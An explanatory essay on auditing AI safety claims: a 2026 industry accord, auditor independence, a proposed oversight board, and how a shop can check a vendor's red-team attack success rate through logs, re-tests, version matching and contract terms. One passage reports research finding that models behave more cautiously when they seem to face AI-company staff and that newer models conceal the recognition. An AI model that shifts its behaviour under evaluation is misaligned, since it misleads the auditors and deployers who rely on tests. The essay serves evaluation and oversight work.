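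Under the Accord, an outside auditor examines the company's controls, so the Accord resembles SOC 2 more than a red-teaming exercise and need not produce a safety score. The reports go to the board, and press accounts of the text mention no duty to publish them, though the signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

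Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed in December to each hire an external auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to check. Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

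### Does the Accord say who qualifies?

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, objects that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells SOC 2 examinations, ISO/IEC 42001 certification, AIUC-1 audits and AI red-teaming. The article's note on her role makes it fairly clear that a rule requiring accredited auditors would bring the company business.

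She appears to be right about the text. Webindia123 and Mascellino both go through all four layers, and neither reports any qualifications or definition of independence. Anthropic could therefore name either METR, which it doesn't pay, or Accenture, which sells products with it, since both would seem to count as an "external auditor or evaluator".

Desai's remedies should be treated with more caution than her diagnosis. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of audits, with accreditation "where appropriate". Disclosure and review would help readers whoever did the audit. But compulsory accreditation would currently favour firms already accredited to audit management systems over nonprofits that know more about how models misbehave. Desai writes that neither kind of expert is automatically qualified to assess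 every part of an AI system.

She says a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. That warning also applies to AIUC-1, a scheme she praises and Schellman audits, because AIUC helps the client repair its safeguards and then tests them.

New York City's experience suggests that defining independence isn't enough. A 2021 city law requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The city's rules bar auditors who helped to develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the seller, which is more than the Accord does. But employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their software. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The Center for Democracy and Technology also thinks the law's scope was too narrow to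 change employers' behaviour much.

### A board to oversee AI auditors

Before 2002, the accountants who audited American listed companies regulated themselves through peer review, as accountants still do for SOC 2 audits. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors of listed companies must register with it and follow its standards. It inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, and it can fine or ban them. The law that created the board also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

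A similar board for AI could register auditors, define independence and re-examine a sample of audits. The clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose would do much of this and also assign auditors to developers. Other proposals rely on "independent verification organisations", which are private assessors that certify models against particular requirements. A discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a section on audits by such organisations.

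Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. Several countries refused to let in inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Lamoreaux (2016) therefore compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differed in other ways too, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

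Oversight hasn't made audits reliable, however. In 2023, the board's staff found that in about 46% of the audits they inspected, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. AI testing has no comparable figure because nobody inspects the testers.

The PCAOB's budget was about $400 million in 2025. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the market in the years around its creation. Those firms tended to do poorer work, so clients may have gained overall, but AI has far fewer evaluators to lose. An AI audit board that began with a handful of leading developers would cost much less than the PCAOB. Desai's concern that smaller AI companies couldn't afford the audits would become serious if the same rules later applied to all AI companies.

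An overseer can become too close to the firms it oversees, a problem known as capture. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used confidential information about which of its audits the inspectors would examine. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct. The risk would be greater for an AI board, because it would recruit from a very small group. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Inspectors with that expertise would often have worked with the developers before or hope to join them.

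**Premature standards.** Krywko writes that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, and recent research shows why it would be risky to set one now. In August 2026, Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied whom they appeared to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when that person was an employee of an AI company, though the effect was small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. If a board had already prescribed a test that models can recognise, auditors would have to keep using it until the board changed its rules.

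That is a good reason not to prescribe attacks, but a weak reason not to set rules for auditors' conduct. Even before anyone agrees on the best way to attack a model, a board could require auditors to keep complete logs, disclose their other clients and recent employers, state what the developer wouldn't show them, and hand over a sample of their files for inspection. Its inspectors could also run back-checks like those in Gujarat, which would give buyers their first systematic evidence of how much two competent testers' scores differ.

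## How a deployer can check a score

Suppose a shop wants to use a model in a customer-service chatbot that can issue refunds. A catalogue lists the model with the line "Attack success rate 2%, tested by vendor V, March 2026". The shop can find many of the possible faults in this score by reading and sending a few emails, so it can do that before running any tests. It may also be able to stop early. For example, if it learns that V tested a different model, it doesn't need to ask for V's logs.

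| Check, cheapest first | Answer that should lower confidence | What a refusal to answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Find the exact claim | V tried only plain harmful questions, or nobody knows whether 2% counts attempts or goals | The seller may be repeating a number it doesn't understand |
| Match the version and configuration | V tested another version, or had filters on that the shop won't have | The score may describe a different product |
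| Ask V to confirm the figure | V has no record of it, or has since revised it | V may owe its client confidentiality; until the client agrees to release it, the figure is only the seller's claim |
| Read the method and exclusions | One attempt per goal, a grader nobody checked, no tests with tools | Secret attack prompts are normal, but a secret method is not |
| Ask who paid and who could edit | The seller chose which results to publish | The seller probably paid and could edit |
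| Ask for logs | The logged successes don't add up to 2%, or answers marked safe are harmful | Little, if V lets an outside expert look instead; otherwise nobody can check the grading |
| Re-test a sample | Far more than 2% of comparable attacks succeed | The claim stays unchecked, however good it may be |
| Set an expiry date | Nobody knows which changes would make the score out of date | The shop has to choose the date itself |

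People refuse to answer for good and bad reasons, and a refusal is easier to accept if it comes with a reason and a substitute, such as a summary. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. A deployer can likewise treat an unjustified refusal as if the answer had been unfavorable.

### Pinning down the claim

A deployer can start by writing the claim as a full sentence, such as "In March 2026, 20 of 1,000 single attempts got version X, without filters, to explain how to commit a crime." It can then ask the vendor about any part it can't fill in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to define precisely what they measure and to state what they left out, so a competent vendor should have the answers ready.

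This exercise alone may show whether the score is relevant to the shop. If V's attackers asked only for dangerous information, the score has little bearing on whether customers can trick the chatbot into paying refunds, and the shop needs a different test.

The shop should also ask how V counted attempts that produced no usable answer. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a study of AI services that guess a speaker's age, recommends that testers state how they counted refusals whenever they report a rate. For an attack success rate, errors and empty replies matter more than refusals. If 400 of V's 1,000 attempts ended in a technical error and V counted them as safe, the rate among the 600 real answers was 3.3%.

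### Matching the version

Deployers often cannot match a score to a model version using public documents. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and seven published safety figures. Only Anthropic had a safety report that named the fixed version customers could call, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the report. One researcher scored the companies, and the other checked the evidence for the scores.

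A deployer may not be able to tell from a model's name whether a reported score applies to the model they use. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call versions with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't show which names correspond. A provider can also change the model and keep the name, as DeepSeek did when it used "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models over nineteen months.

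The shop should therefore ask V for the dated name of the version it tested, and build its chatbot on that name instead of a general one that the provider can switch to a different version. It should also ask which company's servers V used. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, filters content by default when it runs OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own service doesn't apply the same filter. Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that labels each version with a hash and keeps old versions available, which makes it easy to match the tested version of any model it carries.

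The shop also needs to know the rest of the configuration. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the system prompt, the settings that control how the model chooses words, the documents the model can look up, filters, stored answers and the rules that route requests between models. The shop can send V this list and ask what was in place for each item during the test. A score for a nearby version or configuration is a useful hint, but the shop shouldn't record it as a score for its own product.

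### Questions for V and the seller

The shop should find V's contact details itself, because a seller's page could link to a false confirmation. It can send V a copy of the catalogue entry and ask whether V issued the figure, whether it has revised it, and whether it ran other tests on the same model. If V replies that repeated attempts succeeded 9% of the time, the seller's 2% was accurate but selective. When V publishes signed records, the shop can check the signature in place of part of this exchange.

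V's method statement should cover the number of attempts, whether the attacks adapted to the model's replies, how often people agreed with the grader, and the history of changes to the test. The International Network wants testers who refine a test as they go to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The same history would be valuable for red-teaming. If V's first run gave 5% and a new grading rule lowered it to 2%, V may have had a good reason for the new rule, and readers should be able to judge it.

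To check how money and editing may have affected the report, the shop can ask for just the publication clause of V's contract and a written statement of who paid, who chose the tests and who saw the report before release. After the Delve allegations, IANS advised companies to ask a compliance platform what its auditor can see and at what stage. It also suggested asking how many clients the auditor examines in a year and whether the auditor has other business with the platform. These questions also apply to a testing vendor that gets its work through a catalogue.

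Reading the logs takes longer but needs little technical skill. The shop could read the 20 answers that V counted as successes and a random 60 of the 980 that V marked as safe. If V's grader had wrongly passed 5% of those 980, the 60 would include at least one error about 95% of the time. That error rate would mean 49 missed failures, so the true attack success rate would be 6.9%, not the reported 2%.

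### Re-testing a sample

Before testing a hosted model, the shop should get written permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they studied had terms that banned benchmarking or restricted competitive uses in ways that might cover it. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under such a clause, and the press reported that benchmarking was among the concerns. A customer testing its own chatbot is a much less likely target than a competitor, but the same terms may apply to both.

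Suppose the shop makes 200 attempts that are comparable to V's, with the same kinds of goal, the same effort and the same definition of failure. If the true rate is 2%, it should expect about four failures. The chance of 12 or more is

$$P(X\ge 12)=\sum_{k=12}^{200}\binom{200}{k}\,0.02^k\,0.98^{200-k}\approx 0.0008$$

or less than once in a thousand such tests. Twelve failures would therefore be strong evidence that the true rate in the shop's test is above 2%.

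This calculation assumes that V's 2% is exact, but that figure also came from a sample. Suppose the true rate was the same in both tests. If V had 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, the two tests would have 32 successes in total, and the shop's test would have at least 12 of them about one time in 300. If V had only 2 successes in 100 attempts, the total would be 14, and the shop's test would have at least 12 of them about one time in ten.

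Suppose the shop decides beforehand to dispute the score if it sees nine or more failures in 200 attempts. It would then wrongly dispute the score about 2% of the time if the true failure rate is 2%, and would detect a true rate of 6% about 85% of the time. If it instead makes 50 attempts and disputes the score at four or more failures, the chance of a wrong dispute is similar, but it would detect the 6% rate only about 35% of the time.

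If a model has no failures in 50 attempts, the rule of three (3/50) lets a deployer rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 50 attempts.

These figures also hold only if the 200 attacks are all different. If the shop writes 20 prompts and sends each ten times, one weak spot in the model could produce ten failures. Even with 200 different attacks, the result covers only the kinds of attack the shop tried.

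### When the re-test disagrees

Twelve failures in 200 wouldn't show that V lied, because the shop may have run a different test. Suppose it tried each of 200 goals three times and counted a goal as a failure if any attempt succeeded. If attempts were independent and each had a 2% chance of success, about 12 goals (5.9%) would count as failures.

The shop can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

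1. **Check its own test.** The shop reads the 12 failures and confirms that the model received the intended prompts. In the study of age estimation, checking that the service received the intended recording would have revealed one of the main faults at once.
2. **Count and grade as V did.** If only four failures remain under V's rules, the two testers disagree about what counts as harm.
3. **Borrow V's attacks.** V supplies a random sample of its prompts and the shop runs them on its own chatbot. A rate near 2% would suggest that V reported honestly but used easier attacks.
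4. **Borrow V's configuration.** If V's attacks succeed 6% of the time on the chatbot but 2% of the time on the model as V set it up, the shop's own prompt or tools have made the model easier to attack.

If V's attacks still succeed 6% of the time in V's configuration, either the model has changed or the original 2% figure was wrong. The shop can regrade V's saved answers to help tell which. If the answers are genuine and regrading also gives 2%, a change in the model is the likelier explanation.

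The shop may not need to know the cause to make its decision. If its attacks are realistic, 6% is the better estimate for its chatbot, even if V did everything right.

### How much evidence a decision needs

A low-stakes use might be a tool that drafts emails for staff to read before sending. The refund chatbot is a higher-stakes use, because a successful attack costs money before anyone notices. The table below gives a rule of thumb for both.

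| Evidence | Decision it can support at low stakes | Decision it can support at high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | Put the model on a shortlist | Ask for the full report |
| Documented method | Start using the model while people check its output | Choose which further tests to order |
| Signed record | The same, with proof of what V claimed | The same, and hold V to the figure in a contract |
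| Attested run of a documented test | Use the tested version without repeating V's test | Accept the result for that version and spend the budget on tests of the finished product |
| Independent re-run in the deployer's configuration | Use the product until the score expires | Launch with limits, if the attacks were strong and the remaining risk is acceptable |

The shop should read the method before giving credit for a signature or an attested run. Nothing in the table justifies calling a model safe without qualification. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, said the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. Red-teaming still has no agreed standard.

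Stronger evidence, such as an audit, is too expensive for most deployers to commission alone. Brundage and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that auditing a leading developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest assurance level and $1 million or more at the next.

Limiting what the model can do often takes less work than learning more about it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the example of a check on a shop's server that rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the model writes. If the shop sets the limit at $50 per customer, a successful attacker gains at most $50. The difference between 2% and 6% then matters much less, and the shop can test the limit itself in an afternoon.

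### When a score lapses

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to come with validity conditions, the circumstances in which it holds. A certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, and would define which changes require a new review. After such a change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until the review was done. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change has to be to require a new review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends asking a developer to justify how long its safety argument will hold and to explain what behaviour would invalidate it.

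Different changes affect different parts of the evidence:

- **A new model version** makes the old answers out of date. The prompts and grading rules may still be good, so a re-test costs less than the first test did.
- **A new system prompt or filter** leaves V's result for the bare model intact but invalidates any result for the finished chatbot.
- **A new tool** needs its own tests, such as hostile emails for a chatbot that can now read an inbox.
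- **A new attack method** can make a score misleading although the product hasn't changed. V's 2% would remain a correct record of March's attacks.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update should reopen only the parts of an evaluation that it affects. It adds that some models may change too fast for a proposed use to be practical. Srivastava applies this idea in a proposed register that records each result's configuration, review date, expiry date and the components it depends on. A change to one of those components may leave the result unaffected, prompt a review or require a new test. Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions, but a small deployer could keep such a register in a spreadsheet.

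The shop will know about its own changes but may not hear about the provider's. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to prompts, filters and routing, and repeat their safety tests when refusals on a fixed set of prompts change significantly. Until providers do this, the shop can send its own fixed set of prompts every week and investigate any change in refusals.

A score also needs an expiry date, because some changes will go unnoticed. Three months seems a reasonable default for an agent, based on AIUC-1's quarterly tests. By that default, V's March score lapsed in June, and a shop reading it in December should ask for a new one before checking anything else about it.

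### Contract terms

The most detailed recent example for a contract is a clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies. The clause covers purchases of language models and took effect on 19 October 2026. The GSA adopted it as an exception to its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness and stop using a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that weakens a model's safeguards.

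Law Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, picks out further terms that a private buyer could copy:

- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the buyer access to the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- A notice of a harmful change must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the bad effects it found.
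- The buyer may test the system as its own users have it, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the means.

The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. That should prevent a provider's standard ban on benchmarking from cancelling the right to test.

The terms have weak points. The contractor promises only "reasonable efforts," and the seven days run from when it identifies the change, so the buyer may have used the weaker model for weeks by then. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's retirement notice within five business days and try to arrange access to the replacement. Law Zava also notes that a testing period is useless to a buyer without a set of tests. The buyer should keep those tests in a form it can move,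 since providers retire testing tools as well as models. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals service to shut down on 30 November 2026.

A private buyer could add terms requiring the seller to supply V's full report, state who paid for it, and promise that the score applies to the version and configuration on sale. A small customer may not get all of these terms. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests comparing the seller's standard licence with the buyer's requirements to find the gaps, and warns that unrealistic demands can delay or prevent a deal. It also links to model AI clauses from the EU, the Australian government and others.

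### A buyer without testing staff

A small town or a ten-person company can still do the reading and email questions to sellers. It can take those questions from the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as purpose, training data and evaluation. The coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, also offers a template vendor agreement and a public registry of completed FactSheets.

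The answers need follow-up, however. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and drew on interviews with 19 sellers and officials. Many sellers treated the form as marketing or a low-risk chore, and their answers often lacked the detail about testing that a buyer would need. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, not that it is accurate. The paper concluded that FactSheets work poorly as an assessment on their own but well as the start of a conversation. A buyer might pick the vaguest answer about testing and ask for the document behind it, as the more careful readers of SOC 2 reports did.

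A buyer can also run a crude test by having ten employees each spend an hour trying to misuse a trial version in five different ways, for a total of 50 attempts. If several succeed, the buyer has found a problem that was missing from the catalogue entry. If none do, amateur attacks of that kind probably succeed less than 6% of the time. That may be enough assurance for a tool whose output somebody reads, but not for a chatbot that pays refunds.

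For a higher-stakes product, several small buyers can share the cost of a proper test. If a test cost $60,000, for example, twenty towns considering the same chatbot could pay $3,000 each, choose the tester, and own the report. Until they have a result, each town can have a person approve any chatbot action that would be hard to undo.
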